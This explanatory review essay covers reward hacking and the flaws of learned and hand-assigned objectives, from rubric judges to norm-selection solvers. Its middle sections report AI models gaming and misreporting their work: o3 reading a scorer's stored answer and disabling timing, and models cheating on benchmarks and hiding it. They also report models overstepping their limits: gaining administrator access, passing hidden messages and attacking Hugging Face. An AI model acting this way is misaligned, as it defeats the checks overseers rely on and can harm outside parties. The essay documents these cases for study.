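Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons. It found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a new law from information theory. They tested it with a much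 larger gold model (70 billion parameters), and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

### Why ChatGPT talked about goblins

A learned reward can also go wrong in a commercial product. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI describes how goblins and gremlins began to appear in its models' metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

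OpenAI found the cause after a later model made the habit more obvious. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with it as without it. The company then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher.

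OpenAI had applied the reward only to responses with the Nerdy personality, but the habit also spread to responses without it. One likely reason is that OpenAI reused model outputs as training examples for later models. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so it needed a written instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures.

The mentions of goblins were mostly harmless, and they were easy to notice because the word is rare. If the reward had favoured a slightly overconfident tone, users might never have complained. A reader of the lung score could at least find the line for blood type, but this reward had no line for goblins, so OpenAI had to infer the preference from thousands of outputs.

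### Cheating on tests

Most documented reward hacking in current models involves a scorer written by hand rather than a learned reward. When a model writes software, hand-written code can test whether the software works and how fast it runs. The model has still learned from earlier rewards how to get high scores.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 exploited the code that scored its work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code had already calculated the correct answer to check o3's work. o3's program searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the feature that let the scorer time it properly, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

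METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, where the model could often read the whole scoring function, and on one of these tasks it happened in every run. METR found the cases by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another AI model flag suspicious runs for people to review. When METR tried both methods on an older model, both found the same two cases, the AI monitor found two more, and the score check found one more. Both methods probably missed some cases.

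The exploits did not always come from misunderstanding the task. After o3 planned one, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR's human testers, who earned more for higher scores, almost never cheated this way.

When an exploit raises the score, training makes similar behaviour more likely. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to exploit the rewards in the company's production training also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

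Rogero also reports that in 2026, models in training at OpenAI exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this in July when the system crashed, then revoked the access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate. They then broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

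### How common is it now?

Cheating rates depend heavily on the task and on what counts as cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of 23 cybersecurity challenges and audited each run. When the models were not warned about cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it. Models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. An earlier government audit of the same benchmark had found cheating in just 0.3% of logs. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most of them would not admit it when asked.

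Another way to detect cheating is to set tasks that have no honest solution. Anthropic did this in the safety tests reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and *Reward Hacking*, a digest of that card, gives the results. The table compares these results with other tests that measured whether an instruction not to cheat made a difference.

| Model and task | No instruction | Told not to cheat | Reported by |
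|---|---|---|---|
| o3, speeding up AI training | 80% | 80% | Rogero |
| 22 models, cybersecurity | 33.0% | 8.5% | Kouremetis |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible computer tasks | 24.0% | 31.6% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible computer tasks | 13.3% | 3.8% | *Reward Hacking* |

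The instruction usually lowered the rate, but never to zero. The o3 figures come from METR's tests, with only 20 runs for each wording. Asking o3 to use only methods the designer likely intended gave a rate of 95%. That is three more runs than with no instruction, a difference that could easily be chance. The 8.5% in the second row is for a prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Even with that prompt, four of the 22 models cheated more than before, and cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

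The newest models appear to cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The forum author peralice (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of test runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5.

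Part of that improvement may apply only to tests. In one of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The automated graders also flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs that looked honest at first. On a closer reading, the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. These results come from a few days' work, and the post calls them very tentative.

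More capable models don't reliably cheat more or less often. Rogero compares several benchmarks with conflicting results, and in two of them the trend reverses for a single company's models. But the exploits have become more elaborate, so a low cheating rate is harder to trust than it was when o3 wrote code comments describing its tricks.

### A checklist with an AI judge

Code can't check the answers to many questions, such as how to treat a patient. For these, developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a list of weighted written criteria. A language model, called the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and a formula adds up their weights. Rubrics therefore combine a sum of hand-assigned values, as in norm selection, with learned judgement, as in a reward model.

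In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model this way on medical and science questions. For each question, a stronger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, usually with an expert or model answer to work from, and labelled their importance. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding common mistakes had a weight of 0.9. The reward is

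reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Suppose someone asks about chest pain, and the rubric has one essential criterion (call an ambulance), two important ones and three optional ones. The weights add up to 3.3. An answer that only says to call an ambulance scores 1.0 / 3.3, or 0.30. An answer that meets every other criterion but never mentions the ambulance scores 2.3 / 3.3, or 0.70. The judge applies every criterion correctly, but the lesser criteria together outweigh the most important one, as in the border example.

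Rubrics still worked better than asking the judge for an overall mark from 1 to 10 without one. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, scores were up to 31% higher in relative terms when the judge read the rubric and then gave one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues found this method stronger overall than the weighted sum, which they say offers more control but "can be brittle".

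GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain could have come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Scores on a multiple-choice science test, where this is much less of a concern, rose by up to 7%.

### Errors by the judge

Researchers from the same company, including some of the same people, later tested for this directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained models using either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model as the judge. Three leading AI models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference in the marks had to come from the judges.

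All three of the other judges rejected some of the criteria that each model had newly learned to satisfy according to its training judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, the share they all rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% at the end. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly accepted only about 10% of medical criteria. That figure is calculated on a different basis, but the contrast suggests how strongly training concentrates on a judge's mistakes.

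The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- The criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them.
- The judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied.
- The answer covered the right topic but not the specific point.

Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. The training reward did not reveal the problem. Under the weaker judge, it was still at or near its highest at the end of training, although the three judges' score had peaked much earlier. The medical model trained with the weaker judge also peaked early on HealthBench, then lost a quarter of its gain.

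A judge can be too generous without causing any of this. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the true reward plus random noise and a bias, which might favour long or flattering answers. As with the ten norms, a bias shared by every answer doesn't change the ranking. Problems start when training produces answers that increase the bias. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore measures reward hacking by whether the gap between the training judge and a stronger judge grows during training, since a constant gap could just mean that one is more lenient.

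### Errors in the rubric

With the rubric, the three leading judges preferred the medical model trained by the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of questions. When Mahmoud and colleagues then took the rubric away, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, by about one point on a seven-point scale, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

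The rubrics' weights may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on checking that statements were true or that something unwanted was absent. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the criteria for including something to meeting 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

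Multiplying these changes by the weights gives a gain of about 13.4 percentage points and a loss of about 0.2. Even if the model had failed every check for errors and unwanted content, it would have lost only about 4.4 points, and its total would still have risen by 9. As with Dantzig's diet, the designers found it easier to list what an answer needs than everything it should leave out. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of poor answers that earn full marks under rubrics written by a language model.

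A stronger judge removed more than half of the decline in answer quality. The overall quality of the medical answers, judged without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and by 0.95 points when the stronger judge did. For science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points. The remaining decline could come from the rubrics or from mistakes that the stronger judge still made. These proportions are uncertain because all the judges are AI models that may share blind spots, and because the researchers ran each training set-up only once.

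The two faults need different repairs. A better judge would stop giving credit for half-met criteria, but would still give the chest-pain answer 0.70. Changing the weights could fix that score, but would not help if the judge counted "see a doctor at some point" as calling an ambulance.

### Value systems as incentives

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), by the researchers behind norm selection, describes how to design an environment in which an agent is guaranteed to learn behaviour aligned with several moral values while still pursuing its own objective. The example is an autonomous vehicle whose values are safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own objective). Its behaviour depends on how these values are ordered.

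The method combines linear programming with multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent gets a separate reward for each objective. As a simplified example of how the two can fit together, suppose a vehicle can drive fast, scoring 10 for achievement and 0 for safety, or carefully, scoring 6 for achievement and 1 for safety. If safety has a weight of *w*, careful driving has the higher total when 6 + *w* > 10, so *w* must be above 4. With more values and more ways to drive, there is one such inequality for every alternative to the desired behaviour. Each inequality is linear in the weights, so a linear program can search for weights that satisfy them all.

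Some behaviours can't be taught this way because no weights would give them the highest score, as with the compromise bill that scored 0.45 on both values. A strict order of values avoids that problem if the agent has a finite number of behaviours to choose from. The behaviour that ranks first under that order will then always score highest if the weights fall steeply enough from each value to the next.

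This kind of guarantee covers the step from values to behaviour, so it addresses a weakness of hand-set rewards, where an agent may earn more reward by ignoring a value whose weight is too low. It can't show that the values are ranked correctly or that the points for safety measure safety. If the vehicle lost safety points only for collisions, it could learn to pass within an inch of cyclists, and the proof would still be correct.

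## How do hand-assigned scores and learned rewards fail differently?

If a designer counts only collisions when scoring safety, the score is incomplete, whether it goes to a solver or serves as a reward in training. Two theoretical papers study incomplete objectives without assuming their origin, so their results apply, at least in part, to both cases.

### What happens to a value nobody lists?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a machine that changes the world on someone's behalf, under these assumptions:

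- The world has several attributes that people care about, and more of each is better.
- Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them up.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The machine's objective rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. The objective never changes, and the machine improves it as far as possible.

They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.

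Suppose a city has 100 units of money to spend on safety and privacy, and the benefit of each is the square root of the amount spent on it. The city spends 36 on safety and 64 on privacy, for a total benefit of 6 + 8 = 14. Someone then asks a program to improve the budget but gives it only the formula for safety.

| Safety spending | Privacy spending | Objective (safety only) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
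| 36 | 64 | 6 | 14 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 64 | 36 | 8 | 14 |
| 81 | 19 | 9 | 13.36 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The program can't stop at 90 and 10, because moving one more unit from privacy to safety stays within the budget and raises the objective. The same argument rules out stopping at any split that still leaves money for privacy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and note that the final state may not be bad. If every unit spent on safety did twice as much good as a unit spent on privacy, spending nothing on privacy would be right. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the outcome is bad. Suppose that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of well-being, however low, optimising any incomplete objective ends below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

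Diminishing returns are enough to create this situation, given a few technical conditions. They prevented extreme budgets when the objective included both of a city's programmes, but they make the extreme budget more harmful when the objective omits one, because the last units of budget moved add little safety and take away privacy when it is scarcest.

Several of these assumptions fit norm selection well. Any list of values is likely to be incomplete, the objective rises with every listed value, and an exact solver finds the best-scoring answer. But the solver can only add or drop whole norms, so it can't always make the exchange used in the proof. Suppose safety is the only listed value and there are three compatible norms. Street cameras score 0.6, better lighting scores 0.5, and publishing everyone's address scores −0.2. The solver chooses cameras and lighting. The cameras reduce privacy,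 but not to its minimum, because publishing addresses would lower the total score. A norm that protected privacy without affecting safety would score 0, so including it wouldn't raise the total. The harm to an omitted value therefore depends on which norms people proposed.

The theorem applies less closely to learned rewards. A reward model takes the whole answer as input, so its score can depend on features that nobody listed, although it may weight them too heavily or in the wrong direction.

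### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) strictly define a safe proxy. A proxy is *unhackable* if it never ranks one behaviour above another that the true reward ranks higher. Ties in either ranking are allowed.

Their example, which is very similar to choosing norms, is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that gives points only for the attic scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would value the two rooms more. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes.

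This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Compare two robots under the first proxy:

- One cleans only the kitchen every day. Its true reward is 1 and its proxy reward is 0.
- The other cleans the whole house one day in six, chosen at random, and otherwise does nothing. Its average true reward is 0.5 and its average proxy reward is 0.33.

The proxy prefers the second robot and the owner prefers the first.

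Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random behaviours are possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every behaviour. The proof is short for robots that can pick a plan at random and stick to it. Mixing the best plan with the worst in different proportions gives one mixture that matches a given behaviour's true reward and one that matches its proxy reward. If these mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the behaviour on one reward and lower on the other. The problem remains when we consider only behaviours that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness.

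A language model chooses its words at random, so the negative result is relevant to learned rewards. Skalse and colleagues conclude that such rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards only to train a system in a controlled setting, then validating the system before release.

This result doesn't apply to norm selection, because a solver chooses from a finite number of sets and doesn't randomise. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of different options, some useful proxy is unhackable without matching the true reward exactly. But checking that a particular proxy is safe requires knowing the true reward. In the border example, if the country really prefers free crossing to any number of duties, weights of 2 and 1 fail the check because they rank three duties above free crossing.

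The definition is also arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy differs from the true reward only for behaviour that training would never find, such as a robot solving climate change while it learns to wash dishes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a more forgiving definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward for some initial behaviour is hackable only if optimising it gives a worse true result than that behaviour did. The safety-only budget fails even this test, since the total benefit falls from 14 to 10. A society could apply the same test to a solver's answer by comparing it with existing law.

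### Where are the errors?

Hand-assigned objectives can be wrong before the solver starts. The fairness formula in the tax simulation omitted honest taxpayers, the border program let the number of norms outweigh the ranking of values, and the 2018 program divided by a constant that could be negative. These errors stay constant, so a duty wrongly scored 0.4 has that score in every set.

A learned reward's errors vary with its input. It can be accurate on every answer in its training data and badly wrong on a kind of answer that appears only after weeks of optimisation. Developers can't check those answers in advance because nobody has written them yet.

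Learned rewards can also suffer from omissions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes a language model trained to summarise news articles using people's comparisons of summaries. The researchers told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but didn't mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time. This kept its summaries accurate (29 of the 30 that the researchers checked), and labellers preferred them to summaries written by people 84% of the time. The researchers had to infer the omission from the model's behaviour, whereas a critic could have read a hand-written score and seen that it had no penalty for copying.

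### How far does the search go?

A mistake in a score matters more when a program searches harder for high scores. For the best of 1,000 answers, the usual formula gives a KL divergence from the original model of ln 1,000 − 999/1,000, or about 5.91 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula gives only an upper limit. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many times it answers. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice.

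A solver has no original model to move away from, but we can compare its choice with a random draw in which all *K* admissible sets of norms are equally likely. Choosing the best set has a divergence of ln *K* from that draw.

| Search | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| Exact solver, litter game (4 admissible sets) | 1.4 |
| Best of 1,000 answers | at most 5.9 |
| OpenAI's 2019 training for descriptive text (target) | 6 |
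| Exact solver, 9 compatible norms (512 sets) | 6.2 |
| OpenAI's 2019 training for positive text (target) | 10 |
| Exact solver, 1,000 compatible norms (2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets) | 693 |

The comparison is rough because the solver's figures depend on the starting draw. Still, a solver with nine compatible norms searches about as hard as best-of-1,000, and one with 1,000 norms searches far harder than the 2019 training allowed.

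Reinforcement learning usually limits the search with a penalty. The program maximises

average reward − *β* × KL divergence

where a larger *β* keeps the model closer to its starting point. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/*β*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. An answer that the original model would never give therefore keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. An exact solver has no such preference for the familiar, and a bizarre set of norms wins if its total is highest.

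The penalty can fail, however. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a learned reward as true quality plus an error, and shows that whether the penalty fails depends on how rare very large errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows.

Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³. An error above one million then occurs once in 10¹⁸ answers. If training raises this to once in 10,000 answers, the average reward rises by at least 100, but the divergence is only about 0.003 nats. The model behaves as before in 9,999 out of 10,000 answers, and its answers are no better on average. If errors followed a bell curve instead, an error that occurs once in 10¹⁸ answers would be less than nine standard deviations, and raising its frequency to once in 10,000 would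 add less than a thousandth of a standard deviation to the average reward.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, the average reward can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and quality doesn't improve. When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty on divergence does improve quality.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two public reward models. Both appeared to be light-tailed, although the results for one of them on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text with an unusually high reward. Using the best example in 1% of answers would have required 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.03. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the likelier cause is that errors and quality are related, so answers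 with large positive errors tend to be bad.

Promotion scores can't go above 1 or below −1, and this bound rules out the heavy-tailed failure. But it can also hide how bad an outcome is. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that ignores huge losses because its designers capped the reward. Similarly, a norm that risks ten deaths and one that risks ten thousand could both score −1 for safety. Steep weights also undo some of the bound's protection, because they magnify any error in the top value's scores.

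### Are readable scores safer?

Explicit scores seem safer because people can read them and spot mistakes. Two published mistakes test this idea, and both involve a wrong sign.

The first is the constant in the 2018 program by Serramia and colleagues. As printed, the program's objective favours the worst set of norms in their own border example. The paper contained every number needed to discover this, but the group's papers never mention it. The published answer, free crossing with a form for one group of travellers, also looked ordinary.

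The second comes from the 2019 OpenAI work. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue stories in a positive tone, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model, now seeking the lowest ratings, soon wrote nothing else, however innocently the story began. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line.

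The OpenAI mistake was in ordinary code rather than in the learned reward, so it was as readable as the 2018 constant. Readability didn't prevent either mistake, and the OpenAI team noticed theirs because the output was so obviously wrong.

Readability did help afterwards, because an outsider can find the 2018 fault from the paper alone by putting the published numbers into the formula. Outsiders learned of the 2019 fault from the people who made it.

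This advantage shrinks in larger programs. Reading the French consultation site's 14,110 scores at ten seconds each would take about 39 hours. Checking every pair of proposals for conflicts at the same speed would take about 2,760 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. A reader could save time by starting with the winning norms. If the solver chose 50 norms, reading their 500 scores would take less than an hour and a half. This would work well for finding overrated norms, but it would miss good norms that lost because someone had underrated them, and values that nobody had listed.

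Every one of the hand-assigned scores has a meaning that a reader can dispute. The smaller of the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested has 1.4 billion parameters, and hardly any of them would mean anything to a reader.

A readable score also helps people who want to exploit it, for example by splitting a border proposal into several norms. In METR's tests, o3 cheated much more often on tasks where it could usually read the scoring function, although those tasks also differed in other ways. Publishing the scores is therefore safest when the people who propose norms have little to gain from the result.

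### How do the repairs differ?

Someone who finds a fault in a hand-assigned score can usually correct a number or add a constraint and run the solver again. The correction applies exactly where they put it. But if the corrected objective still leaves out even one value, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem still applies to it. Something similar happened to Dantzig, whose solver chose molasses after he limited bran.

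Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore suggest updating the objective repeatedly while the machine works. At each stage, the objective should include the attributes for which a small increase does the most good per unit of resources. In the city's budget, the next unit of money adds about 0.083 if spent on safety and 0.063 if spent on privacy, so a safety-only objective is right at first. The two figures become equal when safety and privacy each get 50 units, and the city should then stop the program.

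This works only if people check often enough compared with how fast the machine changes the world, and if the machine doesn't waste resources. If it could destroy a great deal of privacy for a tiny gain in safety, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss would be to switch it off immediately.

An exact solver goes straight to its final answer, so nobody can stop it partway, at 50 and 50. But its answer is only a proposal until someone enacts it, so people can examine it for as long as they like first.

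A learned reward has no single number to correct. Developers can collect comparisons of the bad answers and refit the reward, but this can also change its scores for other answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves, under its assumptions, that a reward corrected with feedback meets Laidlaw and colleagues' test, so optimising it does no worse than the starting behaviour. The feedback also has to be good. In the 2019 work, labellers chose the same summary of a Reddit post as the researchers only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice and 61% between two researchers.

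### Learning the values from data

Some researchers in the same field as norm selection now learn the scores instead of assigning them. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, ask each member of a society to compare pairs of behaviours. For each pair, the person says which behaviour better serves each value and which they prefer overall. The method learns three things from these answers:

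- a reward for each value, which the whole society shares
- groups of people with similar priorities, and a set of weights for each group
- a way of behaving that suits each group.

Nobody has to decide whether clearing litter is worth 0.4 or 0.6, and people with opposed priorities don't end up in a single average.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulated societies. In one, firefighters balance professionalism (following best practice) against proximity (trying to save lives at all costs). The researchers built in the true rewards and priorities, so they could check what the method learned.

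| Firefighter simulation | Overall preferences predicted correctly | Quality of the trade-offs achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Agents given the true rewards | – | 40.5 |
| Rewards learned from a fixed set of comparisons | 91.5% | 0.0 |
| Rewards learned with further questions during training | 96.8% | 39.0 |

The last column measures how well the learned behaviours cover the best available compromises between the two values. The rewards learned from fixed comparisons predicted more than nine in ten preferences correctly, but the behaviour they produced was useless. They were accurate on examples like those in the comparisons, but not on the behaviour that optimisation led to. Asking for preferences about that new behaviour during training fixed most of the problem.

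The other, harder simulation involved a car with three values: reaching its destination, safety and comfort. Even with further questions, the learned reward for comfort agreed with the simulated people on only about 75% of comparisons. The society had 14 sets of priorities, which the method reduced to between four and six groups.

The method is harder to inspect than hand-assigned scores. Its weights are still readable, so a critic could see that one group of firefighters gives professionalism a weight of 0.55. But a neural network determines what counts as professionalism, and the critic can only test the network with examples. The method also combines the values in a weighted sum, so it can still miss compromises that no choice of weights would select.

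Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people in a society nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly over priorities. They think this is reasonable in fields such as medicine, but it would be harder to defend for values such as fairness, whose meaning people often dispute. The method also needs many judgements. Each simulated firefighter supplied 300 before training began, and the researchers say real applications will need fewer questions during training. Results also varied between runs.

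Learned scores could also go into a norm-selection program, which would save people from assigning thousands of numbers. But the solver would then search every admissible set for the highest learned score, with no penalty for moving away from familiar rules. The firefighter results suggest that accuracy on past comparisons would be a poor guide to whether the winning set was good, so someone would need to ask people about that set before enacting it.

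## Which safeguards help, and against what?

People can judge a winning set of norms better if they know how easily it could have lost and what the alternatives were. Some safeguards supply this information and others restrict what the solver can return, but none addresses every failure.

### How wrong would the scores have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much an answer depends on its inputs. For norm selection, a useful version finds the smallest change in the scores that would alter the answer.

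In the litter game, the duty to clear litter in one's way has a total of 0.3 and the duty to clear all litter in sight has a total of 0. Civility has a weight of 2, so adding 0.15 to the second duty's civility score would close the gap. But the scorers may have misjudged several scores at once. If all four scores for the two duties are wrong by 0.05 in the least favourable direction, both duties total 0.15. The general formula for comparing two sets of norms is

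smallest error = gap between the totals / (sum of the weights × number of norms in only one of the sets)

which here is 0.3 / (3 × 2) = 0.05. Few people could say with confidence that a civility score should be 0.4 and not 0.35, so this answer is fragile.

With many norms, we can use the solver to find how far each score would have to move to change the result. To test a norm that lost, we force it into the set, run the solver again, and see how far the best total falls. Dividing that fall by a value's weight gives how much the norm's score on that value would have to rise for the norm to get in. To test a norm that won, we force it out instead. One run per norm therefore gives a threshold for every value. At the 7 seconds per run that Serramia and colleagues measured in 2018, testing 1,000 norms would take about two hours. Reviewers could then start with the scores closest to their thresholds.

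In the 2020 border example, three duties beat free crossing by 3 to 2 under the older method. Free crossing wins only if the weight of free movement rises above 3. An official who ranked free movement first could now be asked whether it matters more than three times as much as safety, which they may never have considered.

Sensitivity analysis doesn't reveal a missing value, because it can't vary a score that nobody entered. A large mistake can also make an answer look secure. Dantzig's 500 gallons of vinegar would have stayed in the answer after almost any small change in the data, because the entry for vinegar's water content was so wrong.

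### Asking for different answers that score almost as well

A solver normally returns one answer, even when very different ones score nearly as well. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), Brill argued that planners should stop expecting a model to give them "the answer", because models leave out important parts of the problem. He wanted planners to use models to generate alternatives and prompt new ideas.

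Brill, Chang and Hopkins turned this into a procedure in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982), and tested it on a regional planning commission's land-use problem. They found plans that did well on the modelled objectives but used the land in drastically different ways. Their method, called Hop, Skip, and Jump, works roughly like this:

1. Find the best answer.
2. Decide how much of the total score one would give up to see something different. This amount is the *slack*.
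3. Add a constraint that the total can't fall by more than the slack. Then replace the objective with a new one, which is to use as little as possible of what the earlier answers used.
4. Repeat until the new answers stop being very different.

In the border example, this can reveal the option of free crossing, which someone reading a plain list of the runners-up could easily overlook. Under the older scores, six sets of three duties tie for the top score of 3. Twelve sets score 2. Eleven of these are a top set with one duty missing, and the twelfth is free crossing.

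Hop, Skip, and Jump finds free crossing quickly. Suppose the first answer is a passport, the security check and a form for everyone, and the slack is 1 point. The three sets that score at least 2 and share no norm with that answer are free crossing, an identity document with a form for locals, and an identity document with a form for foreigners. If the solver returns one of the last two, the next run must also avoid those norms, which leaves only free crossing. The official sees it after at most two extra runs and can say that it is what the country meant.

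This works only with enough slack. One point out of 3 is a third of the total, so free crossing would never appear with a slack of 10%. The method also depends on how the drafters divided up the norms. It counts an identity document and a passport as completely different, although travellers would hardly notice the change.

#### Evidence from energy planning

Energy planners now use such methods widely, because people may refuse to live near the power system that a model finds cheapest. Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, studied a fully renewable European electricity system. They found that allowing costs to rise by 0.5% opened up a large range of possible investments. Even with a 10% rise, the system still needed onshore or offshore wind power, some hydrogen storage and a stronger transmission network.

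*Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (2021) explains how to find such ranges. For each technology in turn, the solver finds the smallest and largest amount possible within the cost limit. All affordable systems lie between these extremes, but some combinations within them are too expensive. For example, a system with little solar power or little wind power might be affordable, but not one with little of both.

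Searches of this kind can still miss a lot. *ORACLE* (2025) compared existing methods with a new one that maps the whole near-optimal region to a chosen accuracy. On a model of Switzerland's energy system, the existing methods left significant areas unexplored. The new method works for *convex* problems, in which any mixture of two admissible answers is also admissible. Norm selection isn't convex, because each norm is either enacted or not. *G-ORACLE* (2026), a later version, also reviews how planners use near-optimal sets. One study it reviews computed a set for each of several past weather years and looked for designs that belonged to every set.

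*Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people want anything other than the optimum. The participants were 126 residents of Longyearbyen, an Arctic town moving away from coal. The researchers computed 56,050 workable energy systems, costing up to 125% more than the cheapest. Each resident moved sliders for wind, solar power, imported fuel, heat storage and hydrogen, and immediately saw the effects on emissions, prices and the system's vulnerability.

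Residents consistently departed from the cheapest system, which included no solar power or hydrogen storage. Most invested considerably in both. The median resident's system cost 91% more than the cheapest. But when the researchers asked how much extra cost was acceptable, the median answer was 15%, and almost half had named electricity prices as a priority. The experiment is good evidence that people care about things the cost objective omits, but weak evidence of how much they would pay, because they did not have to pay for the systems they chose.

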